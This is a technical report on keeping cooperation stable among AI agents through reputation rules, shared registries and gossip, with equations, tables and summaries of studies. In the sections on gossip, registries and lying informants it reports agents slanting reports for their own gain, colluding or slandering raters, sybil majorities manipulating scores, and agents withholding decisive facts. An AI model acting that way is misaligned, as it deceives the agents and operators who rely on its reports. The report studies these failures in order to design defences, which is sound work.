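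Of the 128 successful rules, 12 are bistable. Under these 12, a bad agent whose partners are both bad stays bad whatever it does, and a bad agent with only one good partner stays bad if it doesn't contribute. Under the strictest of them, the agent with one good partner stays bad even if it contributes. Wei and colleagues sort the 128 rules into four classes by how well they resist agents that never contribute, and the strictest bistable rules all belong to the two most resistant classes. So some of the rules that protect best against free riders also make it hardest to recover from errors.

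### A worked case

The rule analysed at the start is strict in this way, because a bad agent recovers only by contributing alongside two good partners. As before, the only errors are false-bad ones. Each agent acts once per round on average.

In each round, errors reduce the good share h by μh, and recoveries raise it by (1 − μ)(1 − h)h². Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the rate at which h changes:

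dh/dt = h[−μ + (1 − μ)h(1 − h)].

For example, in a population of 1,000 agents with a false-bad rate of 10%, the average changes in one round would be as follows.

| Agents in good standing | Lose it | Regain it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90 | 73 | −17 |
| 500 | 50 | 113 | +63 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

Starting from either 900 or 500 good agents, the number of good agents moves towards the same stable level. Starting from 100, it falls to zero, because a bad agent has only a 1% chance of meeting two good partners. At this error rate, the stable level is 87% and the tipping point is 13%, as in the earlier table.

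The next table adds two columns to the levels given earlier. One shows how often agents contribute at the stable level. The other shows the stable share of good reputations under the equivalent rule for pairs. That rule is "staying", one of the leading eight, under which a bad agent recovers by helping a single good recipient.

| False-bad rate μ | Stable good share | Tipping point | Contributions at the stable level | Stable good share in pairs |
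|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 6% | 89% | 95% |
| 10% | 87% | 13% | 76% | 89% |
| 15% | 77% | 23% | 59% | 82% |
| 19% | 62% | 38% | 39% | 77% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 21% | 0% | none | 0% | 73% |

At an error rate of 5%, populations whose agents meet in groups look almost the same as those whose agents meet in pairs. At 21%, nearly three quarters of the agents that meet in pairs are still in good standing, while the population that meets in groups has collapsed completely.

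The collapse is total because agents can recover only so quickly. For each good agent, the population regains (1 − μ)h(1 − h) good reputations per round. Recovery needs both bad agents and good partners for them to meet, so h(1 − h) is largest when half the agents are good, where it equals 0.25. At μ = 20%, the fastest possible recovery is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which equals the loss. If μ rises above 20%, losses exceed recoveries at every value of h, so h falls to zero.

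The decline can look mild at first. With μ at 21% and half the agents in good standing, the good share falls by only about 0.6 percentage points in the first round. It falls fastest, by about 1.7 points per round, when fewer than one in five are still good. (How quickly a population recovers from small disturbances follows from the same equation and is covered with the warning signals.)

The agents' behavior would show earlier signs. Agents contribute only when both partners are good, so the contribution rate is h², which falls faster than h. By the time the two balance points meet, it has dropped to 25%. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, found a similar gap in pairs, where several stable rules gave most agents good reputations but much less cooperation. An assessor should therefore track both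 the contribution rate and the average reputation, since the average reputation alone can look reassuring for too long.

Real agents also fail to do things they meant to do, for example because a service times out or a budget runs out. If f is the probability that an intended contribution fails, the balance points become the solutions of

h(1 − f − h) = μ/(1 − μ).

With a false-bad rate of 5%, collapse then requires a failure rate above about 54%. That threshold falls to one third at a false-bad rate of 10%, and to 3% at 19%. A population with somewhat unreliable agents and somewhat unreliable records may therefore be much closer to collapse than either rate alone suggests. The 54% threshold agrees well with a calculation by Wei and colleagues, who found that under one of their strict rules, two stable states existed over a range of failure rates about 55 percentage points wide.

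### How recovery and lopsided errors change the result

There is a quick way to check whether a rule has an all-bad trap. Take one good agent in a population where everyone else is bad, and count how many good agents it leaves after one round. It may keep its own standing. It is also a partner to two bad agents on average, and each of them may recover. The expected number is

(chance that a good agent with two bad partners stays good) + 2 × (chance that a bad agent with one good partner becomes good).

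When few agents have good reputations, those reputations die out if this number is below 1 and spread if it is above 1. This assumes that bad agents in all-bad groups never become good, since otherwise good reputations would keep reappearing.

In the worked case, the first chance is 1 − μ and the second is zero, so the number is always below 1. If a bad agent could also regain its standing by contributing alongside just one good partner, the number would rise to 3(1 − μ), or 2.7 at an error rate of 10%, and the trap would disappear. With 50 good agents out of 1,000, about 83 bad agents would recover in the next round instead of 2. The new rule would still be one of the 128 successful rules, because it changes only one of the seven verdicts that can go either way.

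Undeserved good marks can also remove the trap. Wei and colleagues varied the ratio of undeserved bad marks to undeserved good marks under one strict rule. They found a single stable level as long as the bad marks were no more than about 20 times as common as the good ones. Above that ratio, a second stable level appeared, over a range of conditions that widened as the ratio increased.

That ratio is not enough for every value of μ. In the worked case with μ at 5%, the trap disappears once about one bad action in 1,400 receives an undeserved good mark, a ratio of roughly 72 to 1. At 10% it takes about one in 320, or 32 to 1, and at 15% about one in 120, or 18 to 1. The population needs more undeserved good marks to escape as the records become less accurate, and by 15% a ratio of 20 to 1 is no longer enough.

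These results matter for the design of rating systems. A marketplace that worries about fraud may remove every suspicious positive rating while leaving unfounded complaints in place. Each deletion may be reasonable, but together they make errors more lopsided. Deliberately adding false praise would be a poor remedy, because it also helps cheats. It is safer to reduce the number of false complaints and give bad agents a realistic way to recover. (Resetting reputations after a collapse is a separate measure, discussed with prevention and recovery.)

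### How language models judge

A population of AI agents may leave the judging to language models, so the rule in use may be whatever those models tend to apply. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between September and December 2025. They described a group of three, gave its members' reputations and asked whether one member's action was acceptable. Each model judged each of the twelve combinations of reputations and action 50 times. The researchers called the actions X and Y instead of "cooperate" and "defect" to avoid loaded words.

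With only the basic description, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back in almost every situation, much as under image scoring. One longer prompt summarised the principles of the leading eight, and another explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that holding back could sometimes be justified. Both made the models more willing to approve of holding back, especially when both partners were bad. But when exactly one partner was bad, the models approved of it in only a minority of cases. The results were similar when the prompts did use the words "cooperate" and "defect".

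Wei and colleagues describe such judges as too forgiving because they approve of agents that keep supporting a free rider, but the same judges are harsh towards agents that withhold support. Suppose all agents start good and follow "all good, help; one bad, halt", while the judge uses image scoring with a false-bad rate of 5%. An agent with even one bad partner out of two withholds help and is judged bad, so errors spread quickly. The good share falls to 95%, 86%, 70%, 46%, 20% and 4% over six rounds. If the agents met in pairs, it would still be 74% after the sixth round.

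A less extreme judge could also cause a collapse. Each group with two good members and one bad member gives the bad one a chance to regain a good reputation, but it also requires both good members to refuse to cooperate. If the judge wrongly disapproves of half of these refusals, the lost reputations cancel out all the recoveries. In the worked case, any further errors, however rare, would then destroy cooperation. A judge that let bad agents recover more easily would offset some of this damage.

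The agents could avoid these bad marks by always contributing, but free riders would then profit. Either response can undermine cooperation, but the outcome depends on the model. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier three-player model in which image scoring did sustain cooperation among agents that contributed only when all their partners had good reputations.

The test has two weaknesses. The models judged whether an action was "acceptable", which is a lower standard than whether it deserves a good reputation. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so fifty runs of nearly the same prompt are good evidence of how consistent a model is but weak evidence of how it would react to other wordings.

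A larger study of pairs found a similar preference for image scoring, but more variation between models. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models a set of 43,200 short scenarios about people who helped or refused to help someone. Nearly all the models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about bad recipients. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions generally moved towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

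The team then simulated populations of 100 people who applied the different rules with shared verdicts, few errors and a benefit five times the cost. Average cooperation was about 96% around stern judging, 75% around simple standing and 51% around image scoring. It was lowest, at 24%, around shunning, under which anyone who deals with a bad recipient is judged bad, whatever they do.

Prompts changed the models' judgments, sometimes for the worse. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all those tested moved towards image scoring, the opposite of what would help most when verdicts are shared. Wei and colleagues also described a cooperative goal in a prompt, but it had a better effect, probably because it explained that refusing to help can be a justified sanction. Operators who want models to follow a particular rule should therefore spell out the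 verdicts it requires and test the result.

All these models are now several generations old. A search up to early December 2026 found no published test of newer models on the twelve cases for groups of three. The closest evidence is Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which covers 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Chen had agents in two arbitrarily named groups divide points between other agents. In one test on the 15 OpenAI models, a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider had been generous. Eleven models favoured the generous outsider, and the four smallest favoured their own group.

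The stronger models can therefore put an individual's record above a group label. But Chen measured how agents share points, not how they judge others for sharing or refusing. An agent might well refuse to help a cheat and still give a bad mark to another agent that does the same. Inferring a model's rule from its behaviour in ordinary conditions is also risky. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions after real interactions, but responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history of sharply divided groups.

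### Applying the equation to a real population

An assessor can use the equation without knowing how the designers wrote the rule. For groups of three, the assessor has to estimate only six probabilities. An agent can be good or bad and have two, one or no good partners, and each probability is the chance that an agent in one of these six situations ends the round in good standing. These estimates already reflect the rule, the agents' behaviour and both kinds of error. Putting them into the equation shows whether the population has one balance point or three, and the current share of good agents shows which side of the tipping point it is on.

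The assessor probably can't get all six figures from ordinary records. When 94% of agents are good, only about two in 10,000 agents are bad and have two bad partners in a given round. What happens to bad agents in these groups largely determines whether a collapsed population can recover, so the assessor will have to create such groups in a test environment, using the same agents and the same judge.

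The model of Wei and colleagues also makes three assumptions that real populations violate. One is that the population is infinite, so random fluctuations average out. At μ = 19%, the stable level is 24 percentage points above the tipping point. That gap is 2,400 agents in a population of 10,000 but about five in a population of 20, so a small population needs a wider safety margin than the table suggests.

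The second assumption is that agents meet at random. In a real market, agents often choose their partners or deal mainly with the same few. If good agents seek each other out, they protect themselves but leave bad agents with even fewer chances to recover. When agents cluster, the good share can also fall below the tipping point in one part of the market while the overall average still looks safe. The assessor should therefore estimate the good share separately for each group of agents that mostly deal with each other.

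Finally, the model assumes that everyone shares the same verdict on each agent. Schmid and colleagues note that this happens naturally when a central authority makes all the assessments. A single official rating that every agent consults would come close. If agents form private verdicts, a good share of 80% could mean that everyone agrees on which 80% are good, or that each agent distrusts a different fifth of the population. The equation does not distinguish between these cases, although disagreements can spread in the second.

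## Tracing how verdicts reach the agents

Agent populations range from those with no records to those where every agent consults the same registry. A mistake spreads differently in each, so the assessor needs to know where agents get their verdicts.

### No names and no records

Kandori (1992) proved in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that agents who meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation even when they cannot recognise one another and nobody keeps records. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. Agents avoid defecting first because the defection would spread from partner to partner and eventually come back to them.

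Suppose 10,000 agents pair up at random each round. An agent keeps cooperating after a round only if it and its partner were both cooperating before it, so the share of agents cooperating is squared every round. After a single defection, 34% of the agents are defectors within 12 rounds, 56% within 13 and over 99% within 16.

The delay weakens the threat. With the payoffs from Ren and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector), a persistent cheat gains 2 points per round while others cooperate and loses 2 per round once they defect. Cheating is unprofitable only if each round counts for at least about 95% as much as the one before. In a group of 20, where most agents would be defecting after four rounds, about 84% is enough.

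The victims must also be willing to carry out the threat. A victim might prefer to keep cooperating, because its own defections speed up the collapse. Kandori's proof therefore requires that a player lose enough by cooperating with a defector.

Under this arrangement, agents can't tell a mistake from a deliberate defection. If each agent defects by accident once in a million rounds, a population of 10,000 will have an accident about every 100 rounds, and the first one ends cooperation for good. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that a shared random signal can solve this problem by prompting all players to return to cooperation at the same moment. Cooperation then stays close to its maximum as long as mistakes are rare, and Kandori's extra condition is no longer necessary.

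Both results are proofs about ideally rational players. They still matter for AI agents that keep few records, because an agent that trusts all strangers less after one bad experience follows a milder version of Kandori's strategy.

### One mistake among three agents

Under private assessment, agents know whom they are dealing with, but each keeps its own record. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) illustrates the danger with three agents that start out trusting one another. The table extends that example by one step, on the assumption that all three use stern judging.

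| Event | What A and B conclude | What C concludes |
|---|---|---|
| B helps A, but C misjudges it | B is good | B is bad |
| C refuses to help B | C is bad, because it refused a good agent | C's own refusal was justified |
| A refuses to help C | A's refusal was justified | A is bad, because it refused a good agent |

Four of the six opinions that the agents hold about one another are now bad, although all three have followed the rule and only one mistake has occurred. The split is permanent unless someone makes another mistake. For example, if B helps A, C counts this against B because C considers A bad.

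Simple standing would repair the damage, because under that rule helping always earns a good mark. When B next helps A, C rates B as good again. C helps B at the next opportunity, which restores C's standing with A and B. A regains its good standing with C as soon as it helps anyone.

### Which rules survive private assessment

The same difference decides what happens in large populations. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, worked out how opinion about a recipient affects opinion about its donor. Let p be the share of agents that consider the recipient good, and let m be the rate at which observers make mistakes in either direction. Under stern judging, a donor that helps this recipient is then good in the eyes of a share

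p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m = ½ + (1 − 2m)(p − ½).

Opinion about the donor is closer to an even split than opinion about the recipient was. If the donor refuses to help, the split is reversed but equally close to even. With a 5% mistake rate, the distance from an even split shrinks by 10% at each step. Eventually, half the population considers any given agent good and half considers it bad, even if the agent never helps anyone. Fewer mistakes delay this outcome but don't prevent it.

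Under simple standing, a donor that helps wins the approval of a share 1 − m of observers, whatever they thought of the recipient, so each helpful act removes earlier disagreement. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki compared all 16 rules that use only the action and the recipient's reputation, and found that only simple standing was both stable and highly cooperative. Its cooperation rate is about 1 − 2m when mistakes are rare, or roughly 90% at an error rate of m = 5%. Shunning can also be stable, but cooperation under it is only about as common as mistakes.

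With 10% mistakes, even simple standing was unstable when the recipient gained at most 1.1 times what the helper gave up, or at least 20 times, though it was stable at three times. At very high ratios, agents that approve of everyone do better, because refusing to help bad agents saves too little to make up for the damage to the refuser's reputation.

Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, had simulated the leading eight and found that these rules, including simple standing, generally failed to sustain cooperation. Schmid and colleagues report that in a similar model, with 50 agents, a 5% error rate and a benefit five times the cost, only one of the eight rules became common. Agents used it 89% of the time, while most of the others hardly spread.

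Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether a few deviant agents can spread through a large population that already follows a rule, while Hilbe and colleagues asked how often the rule takes over, and is displaced, in a small population where strategies also change by chance. The first question better fits a large market that already cooperates. The second matters more after a collapse, because a rule that can protect existing cooperation may be unable to restore it.

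### More evidence behind each verdict

One way to limit disagreement is to stop a single observation from deciding a verdict. In the main simulations of Schmid and colleagues, each agent privately scores every other agent from −5 to 5. An approved action adds a point, a disapproved one subtracts a point, and a score of 0 or more counts as good. An agent with a score of 5 can be wrongly disapproved of five times in a row and still count as good.

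With these graded scores, three of the leading eight rules reached cooperation rates of almost 90% at an error rate of 5%, and stayed above 80% at 10%. A fourth did somewhat worse. The other four, which include simple standing and stern judging, still failed. They approve when one bad agent refuses to help another, so persistent cheats can earn good marks by refusing to help each other. The best rule for good-or-bad verdicts may not be the best for graded scores, so the assessor has to test the rule and the scale together.

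Schmid and colleagues found that an intermediate number of grades usually produced the most cooperation. On a longer scale, the buffer that protects an honest agent from five mistakes also lets a cheat with a top score defect five times before its label changes.

Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, propose that agents combine several observations and show some tolerance, which they summarize as "look twice, forgive once". Suppose an observer sees two actions, misjudges each 5% of the time, and condemns an agent only if both look bad. It then wrongly condemns a good agent 0.25% of the time instead of 5%, and the chance that two observers disagree about that agent falls from 9.5% to 0.5%. However, a cheat escapes condemnation almost 10% of the time instead of 5%. If the observer condemned agents after a single bad-looking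 action, looking twice would nearly double the wrongful condemnations.

This arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent. If a language model misreads a certain kind of delivery note, it will probably misread the next note of that kind too, so having the same model check again adds little.

### How much gossip is enough

Agents can also reduce disagreement by sharing their verdicts. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip a population needs under stern judging. In one version of their model, each agent takes its verdict on another agent from a single shared source with probability Q, and otherwise relies on its own. In the other version, all agents repeatedly ask a random peer for its verdict and adopt it. Let τ be the number of these rounds of gossip between observations, divided by the number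 of agents. The two versions have the same effect when

Q² = 1 − exp(−τ).

Let r be the benefit of help divided by its cost. If observers misjudge a fraction m of actions and the same fraction of intended help fails, cooperation is stable only when r exceeds r₀ = 1/[(1 − 2m)(1 − m)] and

τ > ln{[2 − r/(r − 1/(2 − 2m))] × r/(r − r₀)}.

The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate m | Minimum gossip τ | Minimum share of verdicts from a shared source, Q |
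|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2% | 0.73 | 72% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.21 | 43% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.25 | 47% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.36 | 55% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.12 | 33% |

A state in which nobody helps is always stable, but a cooperative state is stable only above the minimum. In the second row, a market that takes half its verdicts from a shared source is safe from a few cheats. If a new fee cut that share to 40%, which is below the minimum, cooperation would unravel as agents learned that refusing to help gave them a higher payoff.

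Asking peers becomes impractical in a large population. With 10,000 agents, a τ of 0.21 means about 2,100 rounds in which every agent asks a peer, or 21 million exchanges about each agent. With a shared source, the agents reach the same level of agreement after about 4,300 lookups. A group of 20 needs only about 83 exchanges or 9 lookups. Agents that polled several peers and took the majority view would probably agree sooner, but the model does not cover this.

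Gossip in this model creates agreement without making verdicts more accurate. If 5% of observers wrongly consider an agent bad and gossip continues until everyone agrees, there is a 5% chance that the whole population will consider it bad.

When retelling introduces errors, agents need more gossip to sustain cooperation. Kawakatsu and colleagues measure this noise relative to population size, so among 10,000 agents, a level they treat as high is only about one reversed verdict in 5,700 retellings. A bias toward turning bad reports into good ones makes cooperation easier to sustain. A slight bias toward turning good reports into bad ones makes it harder, although a strong one can help by producing agreement.

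Agents may also slant their reports to serve their own interests. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose how much to give and what to report about its donors, maximizing only its own reward. It reached 99% of the benchmark for full cooperation, so self-interested reporting need not undermine cooperation. But the other agents followed fixed rules, and the result might differ if all of them were learning to manipulate one another.

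### One registry for everyone

If all agents take all their verdicts from one registry, they never disagree about who is trustworthy. But the registry's errors reach every agent at once. At a 5% error rate, a good agent loses the trust of about one agent in 20 when verdicts are private, but has a one-in-20 chance of losing everyone's trust when they come from a registry. Under a bistable rule, such shared errors can make cooperation collapse across the whole population.

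Attackers also have only one target. *AgentValve* (2026) describes the weaknesses of registries that use ERC-8004, the agent registration standard. It cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues, who found that feedback rarely comes with declared evidence of a real transaction and that manipulating scores costs very little. The standard also sets no limit on what a buyer can lose by relying on a score, so an agent that makes a large payment solely because of a high rating could lose the full amount.

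Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, present a more careful design called Cairn. An agent checks Cairn before it uses a tool, a data source or another agent, and submits a rating afterwards. A full-weight rating s, between 0 and 1, adds s to the good evidence G and 1 − s to the bad evidence B. Both amounts halve every three days. With n = G + B, Cairn calculates a confidence level c and a score:

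c = n/(n + 3)

score = c × (G + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − c) × ½.

An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero, so other agents can see that nothing is known about it. One completely negative rating lowers the score only to 0.46.

Chard and colleagues used only the three-day half-life, but the effects of other half-lives can be calculated from their formula. The next table shows these effects for an agent that receives one perfect rating a day.

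| Half-life | Confidence | Time for the score to fall below 0.5 if the agent turns bad | Sudden false zero ratings needed to push it below 0.5 | Time without ratings until Cairn stops recommending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.32 | 1 day | 2 | 4 hours |
| 3 days | 0.59 | 3 days | 5 | 5 days |
| 30 days | 0.94 | 30 days | 44 | 5 months |

Faster decay means that agents are exposed sooner after they turn bad, and that wrongful bad marks fade sooner. But a good reputation then depends on fewer ratings, so a few liars can destroy it. A gap in ratings also does more harm. With a three-day half-life, about eight days without ratings would take this agent's confidence below 0.2. If all agents refused to deal with anyone below that level, an outage that long could leave nobody willing to trade, and no new ratings would arrive to restore confidence.

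The team tested a version of Cairn in simulations with scripted agents, measuring how well it identified liars on a scale where 1 means no missed liars and no false alarms. It reached 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. The result fell to 0.07 when agents refused to use partners below fixed levels of score and confidence, because the refusals prevented the dealings that would have produced evidence against the liars. A strict filter can therefore protect individual agents while leaving the population with hardly any information about whom to avoid.

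Agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad were caught in 95% of cases within the simulated period. But once other agents avoided such an agent, the evidence against it faded, and other agents used it again until new victims reported it.

While honest raters were in the majority, Cairn detected groups of colluding agents, and slanderers who gave everyone zero caused almost no false alarms. Both defences failed abruptly when honest and dishonest raters were nearly equal in number, and Cairn marked nearly all honest agents as bad. If 55% of raters truthfully give an agent 1 and the rest give it 0, its average is 0.55, and at 45% its average is 0.45. Agents that treat 0.5 as the dividing line between good and bad therefore reverse their verdict completely after this small change. An attacker who can easily create new identities can produce a dishonest majority.

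How an agent reads the registry also affects how quickly it sees a reputation fall. Cairn's live score falls smoothly as evidence ages, but an agent that uses a stored copy sees no change until the next rating arrives, and then sees the whole drop at once. The sudden drop could set off a rush if agents react to how fast a reputation falls (see the section on runs).

Poorly rated tools and data sources were also harder to find. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's records by task, the right one appeared in the top five results 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, and 72% of the time otherwise. An agent that searches for warnings about a partner and finds none should therefore not conclude that the partner is safe.

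### Copying earlier verdicts

Many matching verdicts are strong evidence only if the agents reached them independently. In herding, agents copy earlier verdicts instead of adding their own evidence, often for sensible reasons. Suppose agents inspect a seller one after another, each inspection is wrong 20% of the time, and everyone can see the earlier verdicts. Once one verdict leads by two, an agent does better to copy it than to rely on its own inspection. All later agents then copy it, so their verdicts add no new evidence.

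The first two agents are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Otherwise their verdicts cancel out, and the process repeats with the next two agents. The herd therefore settles on the wrong verdict about 6% of the time (4/68), however many agents join it. A majority vote among 101 independent inspections would almost never be wrong.

Saavedra, Smith and Reed-Tsochas (2010), in *Cooperation under Indirect Reciprocity and Imitative Trust*, note that people combine reciprocity with imitation when they decide whether to cooperate, and that imitation can do harm through cumulative advantage, where early success attracts more success. Copying ratings also creates false confidence. In Cairn, twenty copies of one rating would give an agent a confidence of 0.87, when the single real observation justifies 0.25. Cairn's agents read a partner's existing score before they deal with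 that partner and rate it, so some copying seems likely. Chard and colleagues did not include agents that copied ratings in their simulations.

Showing raters the score only after they have recorded what happened would reduce the problem. Using different models as judges may help too, though they can still share blind spots. Chard and colleagues had two models rate the same 3,306 comments by AI agents. The two sets of ratings were strongly correlated (0.85), and the models disagreed most on comments of middling quality.

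### Lying informants and scattered facts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments on how well Claude models judge what other agents tell them. In the first, a model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the model could in principle catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable.

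In the second experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran the experiment 400 times per model.

| Experiment | Mythos 5 | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Routing accuracy when one scout lied often | About 85% | Down to 62% for the Sonnet models |
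| Groups that chose the better option | About 85% | 17% to 36% |

In the second experiment, a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Most groups did much worse than a coin toss, because the agents with decisive facts withheld them or did not press them when the others seemed to agree on a different answer. In a market, one agent might likewise have proof that a popular seller cheats, or that a distrusted one is honest, without changing anyone's mind.

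An agent that is more sceptical of everyone will believe fewer liars but also ignore more lone truthful witnesses. Anthropic concludes that trust must depend on the source and the circumstances. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so stronger models may largely overcome these problems, and newer ones have appeared since August. But the experiments tested beliefs about routes and job candidates, and never let a verdict on another agent affect later cooperation. The assessor would need to repeat the experiments with the deployed models and with reports about other agents.

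### What to record about an information flow

The assessor can trace a sample of verdicts from the original action to the decisions that relied on them, and record the following.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The share of decisions that use each source of verdicts | Too little sharing lets disagreement grow, while a dominant source can mislead everyone |
| How often two agents disagree about the same third agent | Independent 5% errors alone produce disagreement about 9.5% of the time, so a much higher or rising rate suggests that disagreements are multiplying |
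| Error rates in both directions, at the first judgment and at each retelling | Small errors build up along a chain |
| Who writes the ratings, and which operators and models stand behind them | Many names may represent one opinion, or a hostile majority |
| Whether raters dealt with the agent themselves, and whether they saw its score first | Copied verdicts add no evidence |
| How fast old evidence fades, and how long agents keep stored scores | These determine how quickly reputations change and how many agents notice at the same moment |
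| Whether distrusted and unrated agents still get some work | Without it, wrongly condemned agents cannot recover and evidence against cheats dries up |
| Whether corrections reach every agent that received the original verdict | Otherwise a mistake can keep spreading after the registry has removed it |

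## Stress-testing the network with models of bank contagion

An agent can lose its good standing because of what happens to a partner. In the credential scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, for example, if a marketplace falls into disrepute, every seller that depends on its signature looks less trustworthy, even though the sellers have done nothing wrong. Some of those sellers may have vouched for others, who could then lose trust too. Economists have long studied similar chains among banks, and their models can help an assessor estimate how far one agent's loss of reputation would spread. None of the studies in this section tested AI agents.

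### Watts's threshold model

The simplest model, from *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), is not specific to banks. Watts wanted to explain why a small event occasionally sets off a huge cascade in a system that has withstood many similar events. Each member of his network switches permanently from "off" to "on" once a certain fraction of its neighbours have switched. If the threshold is 18%, a member with five neighbours switches as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%, but a member with six switches only after two do.

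Watts calls a member "vulnerable" if a single neighbour can switch it. One switch can start a large cascade only if the vulnerable members form a connected cluster that extends through the whole network. No such cluster forms if members have very few ties, because the network is then split into small, separate pieces, or if they have many, because each neighbour then has so little influence that hardly anyone is vulnerable. Large cascades therefore occur only at intermediate numbers of ties, a range Watts calls the cascade window.

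Cascades near the lower edge of the window come in all sizes. Near the upper edge, almost all of them die out immediately, but a rare one reaches nearly everyone, because members with many ties eventually have several neighbours that have switched. In one set of 1,000 trials near the upper edge, Watts saw a single cascade sweep the entire network, and nothing distinguished the event that started it from those in the other trials.

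### Four models of failing banks

Allen and Gale published one of the first models of bank contagion in 2000. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) explains that the model's four banks hold deposits with one another so that a bank short of cash can draw on the others. These deposits can also spread trouble when withdrawals are unexpectedly large. If each bank has deposits with all the others, each takes a small loss and survives. If each has deposits with only one or two others, the troubled bank's neighbours bear most of the loss and may have to sell long-term assets at a bad price, which hurts banks further away.

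Eisenberg and Noe (2001) worked out who pays whom when many banks owe one another money. A bank that can pay its debts in full does so. Otherwise it divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them:

payment to a creditor = the smaller of (debt to that creditor) and (that creditor's share of all debts) × (outside assets + payments received).

What each bank can pay depends on what other banks pay it, so the method follows the defaults round by round until no new bank fails. In an example from Jackson and Pernoud, a bank owes 1 but has only 0.5, so its creditor receives 0.5. If bankruptcy costs 0.5, the creditor receives nothing.

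In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) used a harsher rule, under which a lender loses the whole loan when a borrower fails. A bank fails when such losses exceed its capital buffer, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Each bank divides a fixed amount of lending equally among its borrowers, so more borrowers mean smaller loans. The model is close to Watts's, except that its links have a direction.

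Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, returned to partial payments and compared the shapes of whole networks. Their banks also owe money to outsiders, such as depositors, who must be paid first. They found that the safest shape depends on the size of the shock.

| Model | What passes along a link | When a member fails | Which networks are fragile |
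|---|---|---|---|
| Watts | News that a neighbour has switched | When enough of its neighbours have switched | Those with an intermediate number of ties |
| Allen and Gale | Withdrawals of deposits | When it cannot meet withdrawals, even by selling long-term assets | Sparse ones, where a few neighbours bear the whole loss |
| Eisenberg and Noe | The unpaid part of a debt | When its assets and incoming payments do not cover its debts | No general ranking, but the method works for any network |
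| Gai and Kapadia | The loss of a whole loan | When its losses exceed its capital buffer | Those with an intermediate number of links |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | The unpaid part of a debt | When it cannot pay its debts, even by ending its project early | Rings under small shocks, and both rings and fully connected networks under large ones |

### Translating loans into endorsements

Models of bank contagion apply to a reputation system if part of an agent's score depends on its partners' standing. An agent that receives an endorsement is like a lender, because it loses part of its score if the endorser fails.

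| Bank network | Population of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Loan to another bank | An endorsement from a partner, or a record of joint work with it |
| Outside assets | Points that an agent has earned through its own conduct |
| Capital buffer | The margin by which an agent's score exceeds the cutoff for being trusted |
| Bank failure | A fall below the cutoff |
| Loss on a loan | Points that the scoring rule removes when a partner falls |
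| Amount recovered after a failure | The part of a fallen partner's endorsement that still counts |
| Outside shock | Anything that lowers scores directly, such as a burst of false-bad errors |

An assessor should first check whether an agent's loss of reputation reduces the ratings it has already given to others. In the Cairn system of Chard and colleagues, for instance, the published formula does not reduce them, so losses of reputation would not spread this way.

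### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 agents each have a score of 60, and others trust them as long as they have at least 56. Each agent can therefore lose up to 4 points and still be trusted. It has earned 40 points through its own conduct. The other 20 come from records of joint work, with an equal share from each partner. If a partner's score drops below 56, the agent loses the points from that partner.

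An agent with k partners loses 20/k points when one of them falls. With four or fewer partners, it loses at least 5 points and falls too. With five, it loses exactly 4, which leaves it at the cutoff and still trusted.

To see whether the fall spreads, suppose that ties form at random and that each agent has z on average. The number of ties then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent chance events. Follow one tie from a fallen agent to its partner. Besides that tie, the partner has X others, where X is a Poisson variable with mean z. It falls if X is at most 3, and then endangers X further agents. On average, each endangered agent therefore leads to

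1 × P(X = 1) + 2 × P(X = 2) + 3 × P(X = 3) = z × P(X ≤ 2)

more. If this number is above 1, a single fall can spread widely. Watts's general condition gives the same formula. The number is above 1 when z is between about 1.1 and 3.9.

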